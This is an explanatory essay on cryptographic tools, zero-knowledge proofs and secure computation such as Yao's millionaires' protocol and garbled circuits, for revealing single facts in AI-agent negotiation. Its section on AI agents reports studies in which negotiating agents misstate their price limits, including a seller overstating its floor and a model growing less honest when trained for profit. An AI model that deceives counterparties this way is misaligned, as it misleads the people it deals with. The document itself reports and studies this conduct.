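# Zero-knowledge proofs and secure computation for revealing single facts about an AI model

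## Private information in bargaining and the cryptography that can reveal one fact

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Secure computation, a related family of cryptographic methods, lets several parties compute an answer from their separate secrets and learn only the answer. Cryptographers developed both in the 1980s. Researchers now apply them to AI models, whose owners may want to show, for example, that a model reaches a certain score on a test, without handing over its weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

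Proving a single fact can be worth a lot in bargaining. People have begun to let AI agents, programs built on language models, negotiate for them. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude agents bargain on behalf of about seventy people for a week, and the agents closed 186 deals involving more than $4,000, as Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Should Know What?* They also describe a difficulty such agents face. A buyer's agent may know that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. It needs the second figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned that figure would know how high it could push the price.

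### A deal that both sides would accept and neither gets

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would still accept, such as a seller's lowest price or a buyer's highest. It usually depends on what the party could get elsewhere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer can get a bag of rice on the open market for $2 and the seller can sell it there for $1, so neither should accept anything worse from the other. The range of terms that both would accept, here $1 to $2, is called the zone of possible agreement. If the seller's lowest price is above the buyer's highest, the zone is empty and both are right to leave.

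Suppose a seller and a buyer negotiate in whole-number prices from 0 to 63. The seller's floor is 37 and the buyer's ceiling is 52. Any price from 37 to 52, inclusive, suits both. A sale creates a gain of 15, and the price determines how they split it.

The buyer does not know the seller's floor. Suppose it believes the floor is equally likely to be 10 or 37, and it can make one final take-it-or-leave-it offer. An offer of 37 succeeds in either case and earns the buyer 52 − 37 = 15. An offer of 10 earns 52 − 10 = 42 but succeeds only if the floor is 10, so it earns 42 × 0.5 = 21 on average. The buyer therefore offers 10. The seller's floor is 37, so it refuses, and a deal worth 15 is lost even though neither side made a mistake. Offering 10 is the better choice whenever the buyer believes the chance of the low floor is above 15/42, or about 36%.

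The seller could say that its floor is at least 30. If the buyer believed this, it would rule out a floor of 10 and offer 37. But a seller with a floor of 10 would make the same claim, because being believed would get it a price of 37 and a gain of 27, while telling the truth would get it a price of 10 and no gain. The claim therefore gives the buyer no information, and the buyer offers 10 as before. A proof that only a seller with a floor of 30 or more could produce would have saved the deal.

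In this simplified case the buyer takes the whole gain of 15, and a seller who sells at 37 is no better or worse off, so the seller has little reason to prove anything. The seller has more reason when the buyer's beliefs are vaguer. Suppose the buyer thinks all 64 floors are equally likely. An offer of *x* then succeeds with probability (*x* + 1)/64 and, if accepted, earns the buyer 52 − *x*. The best final offer is therefore 25 or 26, which the seller refuses. If the buyer learns that the floor is at least 30, and infers nothing more from the seller's choice of that number, its best offer rises to 40 or 41, and the seller gains 3 or 4. A proof of "at least 37" would raise the offer to 44. Better bargaining rules can also reduce losses from missed deals, but a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that they cannot in general eliminate them when both sides hold secrets.

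### Fearon's explanation of war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) applied this kind of reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1, that state A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both states are risk-neutral, they both prefer peace to war when A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. These limits are the states' reservation values, and because the costs are positive, there is always room between them, provided that the states can divide the thing in dispute. In Fearon's numerical example, two players can split $100 or fight over it at even odds, at a cost of $20 each. Fighting is worth $50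 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each of them at least $31.

A familiar explanation of why states fight anyway is that each overrates its chances. If both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. Fearon finds this incomplete. Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they must disagree because one side knows something the other does not, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't share it because each side has private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to misstate it to get better terms. In his model, an announcement that costs nothing to make does not change the other side's demand or the risk of war.

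In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can convince others that it is serious by mobilising troops, because a state that was bluffing would be less willing to risk war. But mobilising could start the war that the state hopes to avoid.

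Fearon's other case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, is more instructive for anyone with a valuable secret. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade, and it had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region than Russia had about Japan. Announcing this would have convinced nobody. Explaining in full how Japan planned to win might have convinced the Russians, but it would also have let them prepare, making the plan less likely to work.

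In Fearon's second mechanism, the parties know everything about each other but still cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Political scientists call this a commitment problem ("commitment" has a different meaning in cryptography). Proof of a present fact, such as a floor or a test score, does not solve it.

### What AI agents do with private information

In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton list undisclosed private information as one reason even very intelligent AIs might fail to cooperate. Their example is a seller who hides its valuation.

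Current AI agents misstate their price limits when bargaining. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of agents haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, and had another language model grade how truthful each agent was about its own limit. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. When one agent knew both limits and the other did not, the informed agent's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models tested. One seller, run on Claude Opus 4.7, claimed its lowest acceptable price was about $1 higher than it really was. Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as it could lowered its honesty score, by up to 0.72 points when it played the seller.

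The same experiments are much weaker evidence that misstatement makes deals fail. In every condition, at least 97.5% of the negotiations between untrained agents ended in a deal, and the misleading agents did not profit, since the side that knew less took the larger share. But the set-up made agreement easy, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's and the agents knew enough about the possible ranges to work this out. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal when both sides were trained jointly for profit.

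Erdogan and colleagues had agents run on ten models bargain knowing nothing about the other side, knowing only that a mutually beneficial price existed, or knowing both sides' exact price limits. Such a price existed in every market they used. Even so, when negotiations were limited to four messages, GPT-5.1 agents that knew only that such a price existed reached a deal in only 70% of them, compared with 93.3% when they knew both price limits.

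Those extra agreements were lopsided. The researchers scored each agreement by multiplying the two sides' gains and scaling the result, so that an equal split scores 1 and a price at either party's limit scores 0. (In the running example, a price of 44 scores almost 1, and a price of 38 or 51 scores 0.25.) The average for GPT-5.1's agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24 under full disclosure. When only one offer and one reply were allowed, its sellers took 97.3% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. An agent that discloses its private information can therefore reach a deal and gain almost nothing from it. Secrecy isn't always better, though. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall result for seven of the ten models, counting failures as zero.

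### Why reveal one fact and keep the rest

For an AI agent, opening the books would mean handing over its weights and instructions. An owner has good reason to refuse, because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and an inspector who promises to delete a copy cannot easily show that no other copy exists. A buyer who held a copy of the seller's agent and its instructions could also rehearse the negotiation ten thousand times to find the lowest price the agent will accept and the phrasing that gets it there soonest. Japan's difficulty applies here too, because a disclosure complete enough to prove the agent's strength would also weaken it.

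A research agenda on AI conflict from the Effective Altruism Foundation contains an early proposal for revealing one fact about an agent while hiding another. An agent might protect what it values from threats by adopting a surrogate goal, a decoy that others can threaten without doing real harm. The decoy works only if a threatener believes in it, so the agenda suggests a zero-knowledge proof that would reveal the surrogate goal but not how the agent would respond to a threat. The agenda gives no construction for this proof. It also says that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have easily identifiable goals, and it is hard to prove that a system has a goal without knowing where in the system to look.

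### Commitments, predicates and zero-knowledge proofs

For cryptography to work, the fact must therefore be stated as a predicate, which is a precise yes-or-no statement about hidden data that a computer can check. "The floor is at least 30" is a predicate once the floor is recorded as a number. "This model answers at least 80 of these 100 questions correctly" is also a predicate, given an answer key. "This model is trustworthy" becomes one only when somebody specifies a computation that determines whether it is true.

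The hidden data must also stay the same. A commitment is a short string that fixes a hidden value, such as a set of weights, so that its owner cannot change it later unnoticed. To commit to 37, the seller can join it to a long random number, put the result through a hash function, and send the buyer the output. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any data into a short string and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. Without the random number, the buyer could hash all 64 possible floors and see which one matched. If the seller later reveals both numbers, the buyer can recompute the hash and compare. The seller cannot pass the string off as a commitment to 45, because it would have to find a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible.

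None of this guarantees that the committed number is true. A seller can commit to a false figure of 45 from the start and still give valid proofs about it. Evidence from outside the cryptography, perhaps a supplier's signed invoice for the goods, has to show that the number is accurate.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. For example, suppose there are two balls, identical except that one is red and the other is green, and the verifier is colour-blind. The prover wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. The verifier shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, brings one out at random and asks whether it is the same ball as before.

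A prover who can see two colours always answers correctly, so an honest proof of a true statement succeeds, a property called completeness. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. This illustrates soundness, which means that a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. The verifier learns nothing about which ball is red, because he knew the right answer to every question before he asked it and could have written out the whole record himself. Cryptographers therefore call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have produced a convincing imitation of everything he saw.

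The proof about the seller's floor uses arithmetic instead of balls. A floor of 37 is at least 30 because the difference, 7, is not negative. Six binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 63, and 7 is 000111. The seller commits to each digit separately, using a type of commitment that allows hidden values to be added. The seller then proves that each digit is 0 or 1, without showing which, and that together the digits represent the committed floor minus 30. A seller with a floor of 10 would have to represent −20 in six binary digits, which is impossible.

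The ball game needs a live verifier to choose the questions. Computer protocols often replace the verifier with a hash function. The prover computes each question by hashing its own earlier messages, which gives it no practical way to steer the result, and produces a file that anyone can check at any time. In a negotiation this is a drawback, because the buyer can pass the file on to the seller's other customers.

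### Secure two-party computation

Some facts belong to neither side alone. Whether the floor is below the ceiling depends on both 37 and 52, and neither party can prove it from its own number. Secure two-party computation is a protocol by which two parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the agreed output. Cryptographers define its security by comparison with an ideal trusted mediator. Each party whispers its number to the mediator, who works out the answer, announces it and keeps everything else quiet. The real protocol has no mediator, only messages between the two parties, and it is secure if those messages teach neither of them more than the mediator's announcement would have done. (A sealed processor that both parties trust can also play the mediator's part.)

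Even a perfect mediator reveals whatever its answer implies. If it announces that the floor does not exceed the ceiling, the buyer can rule out every floor from 53 to 63, and the seller can rule out every ceiling from 0 to 36. What an observer learns about a secret from the permitted answers themselves is called leakage, and no improvement in the protocol will stop it. The mediator also does not check its inputs, so if the seller reports a floor of 45, the answer will be based on 45, whatever the true floor is.

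Protocols differ in how much cheating they withstand. The more efficient ones protect the secrets only if both parties follow the steps, but they do so even if a party later studies the messages to learn more. Stronger ones remain secure even if a party sends arbitrary messages, often by requiring each party to attach zero-knowledge proofs that its messages follow the rules. A cheating party can still quit early and leave the other without an answer.

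A proof concerns one party's committed data and needs no secret from the verifier, whereas secure computation combines the secrets of two parties and requires both to take part. The choice between them would have decided whether the failed sale went through. The buyer already believed that the floor was 10 or 37, both below its ceiling of 52, so a mediator's announcement that a deal was possible would have told it nothing new, and it would still have offered 10. It needed a proof that the floor was at least 30, which would have ruled out 10. But if a buyer is about to leave because it suspects a floor above 52, that proof would only make it more likely to go. The seller could try proving that its floor is at most some higher number, but it doesn't know the buyer's ceiling, so it would have to guess a number low enough to persuade the buyer to stay. A joint computation can check whether the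 floor is below the ceiling, so the seller doesn't have to guess.

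## Yao's millionaires' problem as a test for whether a deal is possible

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. Comparing the most a buyer will pay with the least a seller will accept in the same way shows whether there is a zone of possible agreement, because a deal is possible when the buyer's number is at least as large as the seller's. *An Efficient Solution to The Millionaires' Problem based on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (Lin, 2005) describes this use for an internet seller who wants to know whether a buyer will meet its lowest price, but does not want to reveal that price before there is a deal.

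Yao listed "oblivious negotiation" among the applications. In his example, Alice is trying to sell Bob a house. Each has a negotiating strategy, and the two strategies together determine the outcome, either no deal or a sale at some price. A secure computation would tell them only the outcome.

### Yao's first protocol

Yao explained his protocol using fortunes of 1 million to 10 million. It works the same way for the 64 prices in the running example, where the buyer's ceiling is 52 and the seller's floor is 37. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a number with the buyer's public key but only the buyer can decrypt it.

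1. The seller picks a long random number *x* and encrypts it with the buyer's public key. Call the result *k*.
2. The seller subtracts its floor and sends the buyer *k* − 37.
3. The buyer adds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 63 to this number and decrypts all 64 sums. The sum at position 37 is *k*, which decrypts to *x*. The others decrypt to numbers that look just as random, so the buyer cannot tell which one is *x*.
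4. The buyer picks a random prime number *p*, about half as long as *x*, and replaces each decrypted number with its remainder on division by *p*. If any two remainders are less than 2 apart, it tries another prime.
5. The buyer sends *p* and the 64 remainders in order, but first adds 1 to every remainder after position 52.
6. The seller looks at position 37 and finds the remainder of *x*, unchanged. Its floor is therefore no higher than the buyer's ceiling. Had the ceiling been lower than 37, the seller would have found the remainder plus 1.
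7. The seller tells the buyer the answer.

The buyer learns nothing from *k* − 37, because it would look equally random whatever the floor was. The seller receives 64 remainders but knows what only one of them should be, so it cannot tell whether the buyer added 1 to any of the others. The buyer sends remainders because, if it sent the decrypted numbers in full, the seller could encrypt each of them again with the public key and see which ones had changed. The seller could also encrypt random guesses in the hope of hitting one of the other 63 sums. Yao's definition of privacy allows for this, and requires only that such guessing would almost certainly fail within any reasonable amount of computation.

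The drawback is that the buyer has to decrypt one number for every price the seller might have in mind. That means 64 decryptions here and more than 4 billion if the prices are 32-digit binary numbers, and each extra binary digit doubles the total. Yao called the protocol impractical for large ranges, but he also proved that the parties can do much better whenever a small circuit of logic gates can compute the function. The number of bits they must exchange then grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, and a very small circuit can compare two numbers.

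### Comparing digits instead of prices

Lin's method, known as the Lin–Tzeng encoding after Lin and the thesis supervisor Wen-Guey Tzeng, takes work proportional to the number of digits. It uses the fact that the larger of two binary numbers of equal length has a 1 at the first digit where they differ. In binary, 52 is 110100 and 37 is 100101. They first differ at the second digit, where 52 has the 1.

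The buyer lists every opening stretch of its binary number that ends in 1. For 52 these are 1, 11 and 1101. Lin calls this list the 1-encoding. The seller takes every opening stretch of its number that ends in 0 and changes the final 0 to a 1, which gives the 0-encoding. For 37 the stretches are 10, 100 and 10010, so the list is 11, 101 and 10011. Both lists contain 11. A shared string means the numbers agree up to some digit, where the buyer has a 1 and the seller has a 0, so the buyer's number is larger exactly when the lists share a string. With the prices swapped, the buyer's list would be 1, 1001 and 100101 and the seller's would be 111, 11011 and 110101, with no match. Equal prices also give no match, so a seller that would accept its exact floor of 37 should enter 36.

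The parties still have to look for a match without showing each other their lists. Lin uses a type of encryption in which anyone can multiply two encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The buyer makes a table with two cells for each digit of its ceiling. It puts an encrypted 1 in the cell for the digit's value and an encrypted random number in the other.

| Digit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
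|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell for 0 | random | random | 1 | random | 1 | 1 |
| Cell for 1 | 1 | 1 | random | 1 | random | random |

The seller receives the table but cannot read it, since all twelve encrypted cells look random. To test the string 11, the seller multiplies the "1" cell of the first digit by the "1" cell of the second. The product is an encrypted 1, though the seller cannot see this. For 101 and 10011, at least one of the multiplied cells encrypts a random number, so the product is an encrypted random number too.

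The seller then raises each product to a random power, which leaves a 1 unchanged and randomizes the others. It adds three random entries to bring the total to six, because the number of strings would reveal how many 0s its floor contains. It also shuffles the entries, because the position of the match would reveal the first digit where the two prices differ. The buyer decrypts all six and finds a 1, so it knows that its ceiling is higher. This takes six encryptions and six decryptions, compared with 64 decryptions in Yao's first protocol. For 32-digit numbers, it takes 32 of each.

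### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Yao introduced the garbled circuit a few years after the millionaires' problem. The method works for any function that the parties can write as a circuit of logic gates. A comparison needs only AND gates, which output 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR gates, which output 1 if their inputs differ.

The comparison circuit reads both prices from the last digit to the first and carries along a single bit, which starts at 1. Where the two digits are equal, the bit stays the same. Where they differ, the buyer's digit replaces it. With *b* for the buyer's digit, *s* for the seller's and *c* for the carried bit, the rule is

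new *c* = *b* XOR ((*b* XOR *c*) AND (*s* XOR *c*)),

which uses one AND gate per digit. For 52 and 37, the last digits are 0 and 1, so the bit becomes 0. The next three pairs are equal. At the pair after that the buyer has a 1 and the seller a 0, so the bit becomes 1, and it stays at 1 because the first digits are equal. A final 1 means that the ceiling is at least as high as the floor, with ties included.

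One party, the garbler, encrypts this circuit and the other, the evaluator, runs it. Suppose the seller is the garbler. For every wire in the circuit, it picks two random strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it then makes a table with a row for every combination of inputs. Each row contains the correct output label, encrypted with that row's two input labels, and the seller shuffles the rows. A buyer that holds one label for each input wire can decrypt only one row, which gives it one label for the output wire. The buyer cannot tell whether this label stands for 0 or 1, but can use it at the next gate. The seller reveals what the labels mean only for the last wire, which carries the answer.

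To start, the buyer needs labels for both prices. The seller can send the labels for its own digits, since the labels are random strings. But the buyer can't ask for the labels for 110100 without giving away its ceiling. If the seller instead sent both labels for every digit, the buyer could run the circuit with all 64 possible ceilings and find the seller's exact floor.

Oblivious transfer solves this problem. In this protocol, a sender offers two messages and a receiver obtains one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. Moreno's *Secure Multi-Party Computation* describes a version based on a function that anyone can compute but only the sender can reverse. The receiver picks two random numbers, applies the function to the one in the position of the message it wants, and sends the resulting pair. Both numbers look equally random to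 the sender, who reverses the function on each and uses the results to mask the two messages. One result is the receiver's original random number, so the receiver can unmask that message but not the other. The buyer does this once for each digit of its ceiling.

Sending the tables takes most of the resources a garbled circuit needs. The original method needs four encrypted rows per gate. *Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015) presents a technique called half-gates, which needs two rows for an AND gate and none for an XOR gate. According to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), the two rows take up 32 bytes. The tables therefore take up 192 bytes for six-digit prices and about 2 kilobytes for 64-digit prices, not counting the input labels and the oblivious transfers. Lin's method would need about 98 kilobytes for 64-digit prices if the encryption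 used 2,048-bit numbers.

Oblivious transfer can also settle a small comparison without a circuit, as Moreno points out. The buyer would offer 64 messages, one for each possible floor, with "yes" in every message up to number 52 and "no" in the rest, and the seller would collect number 37. Like Yao's first protocol, this takes one message per possible price. *TAMI-MPC* (2026), a paper on the private use of neural networks, describes how current systems compare large numbers with fewer messages. They split a 32-digit binary number into eight blocks of four digits. Each block needs only 16 messages, making 128 in all, and a second step merges the eight results.

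These improvements have made the test fast. *Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison* (Damgard, Geisler and Kroigard, 2008) reports an implementation that compared two 16-bit numbers in 0.28 seconds. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) uses a garbled circuit that does more than compare. A ransomware attacker and a victim each enter a private number, and the circuit outputs a ransom, or 0 if there is no deal. This took between 19 and 41 milliseconds, depending on how precisely the circuit represented a probability. An AI agent takes much longer than that to write an offer, so speed is no longer a reason to leave the test out.

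### Parties that do not follow the steps

As described, all the protocols above protect the secrets only if both parties follow the steps. Cryptographers call this passive security, as opposed to active security, which holds whatever a party sends.

Lin's table shows the difference. A dishonest buyer can put an encrypted 1 in all twelve cells. Every string on the seller's list then produces a match, and by counting the matches the buyer learns that the floor contains three 0s, which is true of only 20 of the 64 possible floors. The seller cannot detect this because it cannot read the table. Similarly, in the version of oblivious transfer that Moreno describes, a receiver can unmask both messages by applying the function to both of its random numbers. With garbled circuits, a dishonest seller could encrypt a different circuit, such as one that tests whether the buyer's ceiling is odd.

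Lin considers another trick, in which the seller prepares strings for only the first half of its digits and sends random entries for the rest. In the running example, the seller would use 11 and 101 but leave out 10011, just as an honest seller with a floor of 39 (100111) would. Yao had already observed that no protocol can stop a party from behaving as if it had a different number. He therefore counted cheating as successful only if a party's behaviour fits no possible number and the other side fails to notice. The buyer's table of 1s meets this definition, but the seller's shortened list doesn't, because it only misstates the floor.

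The parties could expose successful cheating by revealing all their private calculations afterwards, but this would also reveal their prices. Yao proved that they can make the probability of successful cheating as small as they like without this disclosure. Lin's remedy for the table is to have the buyer prove in zero knowledge that every column contains exactly one encrypted 1. Tassa and Yanai note in *The Multiple Millionaires' Problem* that there are also efficient general methods for converting a passively secure protocol into an actively secure one. Moreno also describes covert security, a level between passive and active security at which a cheat is very likely to get caught. It is often more efficient than active security, and it may be enough for companies that would lose customers if their agents were caught cheating.

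### Leaving with the answer

In Yao's first protocol, the seller learns the answer first and is then supposed to tell the buyer. The seller could instead lie or disconnect. Active security can prevent the lie, but nothing can force the seller to send another message. The protocol is therefore not fair, because fairness requires that neither party can obtain the answer while denying it to the other.

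Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties cannot always guarantee fairness. In his setting, two computers exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every stage, each has a default bit that it would output if the other stopped responding. The two defaults are independent at the start and match at the end, so some message must bring them closer together. A party that doesn't want the likely result can quit at that point. If honest parties always agree, then in any protocol of *r* rounds one side can shift the probability of the other's result by at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so more rounds can reduce the bias but never remove it.

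Cryptographers long took this to mean that two parties could compute nothing of interest fairly. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (2008) that the millionaires' problem is an exception when the range of values is small. In their protocol, a preparatory computation splits the answer into pieces, which the parties then exchange over 64 rounds, one for each price. Each party can read the answer in the round that matches its own price, round 37 for the seller and round 52 for the buyer, and neither sees when the other gets it. If one party quits before the other has its answer, the other assumes that the quitter's price was the number of the last round the quitter reached, and compares that number with its own price.

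Suppose the seller reads the answer in round 37 and disconnects. The buyer assumes a floor of 37, compares it with its own ceiling of 52 and correctly concludes that a deal was possible. If the buyer's ceiling had been 30 and the buyer had disconnected after reading its answer in round 30, the seller would have compared 30 with 37 and correctly concluded that no deal was possible. The method works because the answers arrive in order of price, so a party that is still waiting must have the higher number.

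Like the computation in Yao's first protocol, the number of rounds in a fair protocol grows with the number of possible prices. At 50 milliseconds a round, 64 possible prices take about three seconds, but 32-bit prices would take nearly seven years. Agents with a wide price range would have to use coarser price steps or accept some unfairness. Some unfairness may be tolerable in a yes-or-no test, because a seller that has just learned that a deal is possible usually wants the buyer to know too, so the buyer stays.

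### Asking for a price as well

Two parties that know a deal is possible still have to agree on a price, which may take a long time. The circuit could compute one for them. *Ideal electronic negotiations*, a US patent from the 1990s, proposes that the seller and buyer enter their reservation values and, if a deal is possible, trade at the average. In the running example this is (37 + 52)/2 = 44.5, which divides the gain equally.

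But the average also reveals both secrets. The buyer, whose number is 52, can find the seller's floor by doubling the price and subtracting: 2 × 44.5 − 52 = 37. The patent acknowledges this leakage, which better cryptography cannot stop. Rounding the average down to a whole number barely helps, because the buyer can still infer from a price of 44 that the floor is 36 or 37. Grigoriev, Kish and Shpilrain point out in *Yao's Millionaires' Problem and Public-Key Encryption Without Computational Assumptions* that two parties cannot compute any sum privately, since each can subtract its own number from the total. In a comparison, many numbers lead to the same answer, so it reveals an exact value only at the edge of the range, for example when a seller with a floor of 63 hears that a deal is possible.

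In the patent's scheme, the computation also produces a signed commitment to trade, so the buyer learns the seller's floor too late to push down the price of that sale. The buyer could still use the floor the next time the two negotiate, or sell it to another customer. Early exit is a greater danger here than in the yes-or-no test, because a buyer that receives the average first could work out the floor, disconnect before the seller has anything it can enforce, and come back later with an offer of 37.

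The patent addresses this with an "invisible" trustee, who acts only if one party stops and the other asks the trustee to complete the deal. Both sides therefore have to trust a third party, though only as a last resort. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) shows that two parties can limit, but not eliminate, the advantage of quitting without a trustee whenever one side's possible inputs or the possible results are few enough, as they are with 64 prices.

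The circuit can also choose a price that reveals less. Frikken and Atallah propose that it first test whether any agreement is possible and, if so, pick a price at random from those both sides would accept. In the running example, it would draw a whole number from 37 to 52. The average price is still 44.5, so neither side does worse in the long run, although a single draw can leave one of them with no gain. If the draw is 44, the buyer learns for certain only that the floor is 44 or lower. The buyer can still guess the floor better than before, because a floor of 44 would have produced that price with probability 1/9 and a floor of 0 with probability 1/53.

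## The Danish sugar-beet auction and the problem of dishonest inputs

In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded with one another through a secure computation that hid their price limits from everyone. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who built the system, call it the first large-scale practical use of the technology in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*.

Denmark's sugar-beet farmers all sold their crop to Danisco, the only company in the country that processed it. Their contracts gave them the right and the duty to deliver a certain amount. Farmers could sell these contracts to each other, but sales were rare and mostly negotiated privately. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beets, production had to move to the farms where it was most profitable, and the farmers needed a national market for the contracts.

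The organisers chose a double auction, in which many buyers and sellers bid at once. Each farmer states how much he would buy or sell at every possible price. *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, reproduces a sample bid in which a farmer will buy 100 tons if the price is 700 kroner or lower, and 300 tons if it is 400 or lower. As the price rises, total demand falls and total supply grows. Everyone trades at the clearing price, where demand equals supply.

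### Who should run the market

Somebody had to collect the bids. Danisco already administered the contracts, but a bid shows how productive a farm is and how well its owner is doing, and Danisco could have used that knowledge when it next renegotiated terms with the farmers. Even if it never did, farmers who feared this might have bid differently. The growers' association, DKS, could not run the auction alone either, because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. A consulting firm would have been expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on who could see the data and who would be responsible for a leak.

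Even without names, the bids would have shown Danisco how much farmers wanted to buy or sell at prices other than the clearing price. A monopolist could use this when setting the price of expanding or reducing its processing capacity. Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project behind the system, therefore each ran a server, and the three servers together did the auctioneer's job.

### Splitting a bid among three servers

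The system used secret sharing, a way to split a number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 20 tons. His computer picks a random number, say 57, and calculates 20 + 57, 20 + 2 × 57 and 20 + 3 × 57. It divides each result by 101 and keeps the remainders, which are 77, 33 and 90. Each server gets one of these shares. The shares lie on a straight line that starts at 20 and wraps around at 101. Two points determine a line, so any two servers could combine their shares to recover the 20. A single share reveals nothing about the quantity, because every possible quantity would produce that share with some random number.

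A second farmer wants 30 tons and draws the random number 84, so his shares are 13, 97 and 80. Each server adds the two shares it holds and again keeps the remainder. The results, 90, 29 and 69, are shares of the total. The line falls by 61 from the first server to the second, so it starts at 90 + 61 = 151, which leaves a remainder of 50, the total in tons. The servers can therefore add up all the farmers' demand without seeing what any one farmer wants. The real system worked the same way but used a prime number of 65 binary digits instead of 101.

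The auction had 4,000 possible prices. The servers first compared total demand with total supply at the middle price, using a protocol for comparing hidden numbers. If demand was larger, the clearing price had to be higher, which ruled out the lower half. Each comparison halved the remaining prices, so about 12 comparisons were enough. The servers could make each result public, because anyone who knows the clearing price can work out which side was larger at every other price. They then revealed the amount each farmer would buy or sell at the clearing price, along with any marginal bids needed to settle a mismatch between supply and demand.

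On 14 January, a representative of each of the three organisations plugged in a USB stick holding the secret keys for that organisation's server and typed a password. The servers were ordinary laptops. The computation took about thirty minutes, according to ERCIM News, and covered 1,229 bidders and about 9 million numbers. Farmers traded production rights for about 25,000 tons of beets. In test runs with random bids, Bogetoft and colleagues found that with 500 or more farmers the servers spent longer decrypting the shares than searching for the price. About 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to them that their bids stayed confidential. The organisers later ran the auction a second time.

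The system was only passively secure. Two servers could have pooled their shares and read every bid, and one server could have spoiled the result by sending wrong numbers. The designers accepted this because none of the three organisations seriously expected the others to attack. All three wanted to avoid holding the farmers' data. The designers worked out how to guard against farmers who tampered with the bidding software, but judged the risk too small to justify the extra computation.

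### Private inputs and true inputs

No secure computation, however strong, can tell whether a farmer who bids 400 kroner would really pay 500.

A farmer might have misstated his limit because he feared what Danisco would do with the information, or because he wanted a better price. Secure computation removed the first reason but not the second, because a bid still influences the price even if nobody ever sees it.

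With only two parties, the wish for a better price does serious damage. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself. It knows the other's value only as a random draw, independent of its own, from a range in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so either party might turn out to value the object more. Both parties are risk-neutral. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then meet all three of these conditions when each party does the best it can against the other:

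- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider puts in money.

A mediator with money to spend could meet the first two. Whenever the reported ceiling is above the reported floor, it could charge the buyer the seller's floor and pay the seller the buyer's ceiling. Each party's report would then affect whether there is a deal but not the price that party gets, so neither would have a reason to lie. In the running example, the buyer would pay 37, the seller would receive 52, and the mediator would lose 15, which is the entire gain from the sale. No other scheme achieves this with a smaller average subsidy. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, which equals the expected gain from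 trade.

The theorem does not apply when a deal is certain to be possible, because the parties can fix a price in advance. When the seller's floor was either 10 or 37 and the buyer's ceiling was 52, a fixed price of 45 would have suited both sides whichever floor the seller had. The theorem can also fail when only a few values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 always produces it. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, the theorem holds again.

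### Why a better protocol does not escape the theorem

The theorem covers every possible procedure because of an argument called the revelation principle. A mediator can replace any bargaining procedure, with any number of offers or encrypted messages, in which each party uses its best strategy given the other's. Each party tells the mediator its value, and the mediator works out what the two strategies would have led to and carries out that result.

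Neither party can gain by lying to this mediator. If a seller reports 45 instead of 37, the mediator simply acts as a seller with a floor of 45 would have. The seller could have done the same in the original procedure and had already found that it would not gain from it. Every procedure therefore has the same results as some mediator to whom both parties tell the truth, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to prove that no such mediator can meet the three conditions.

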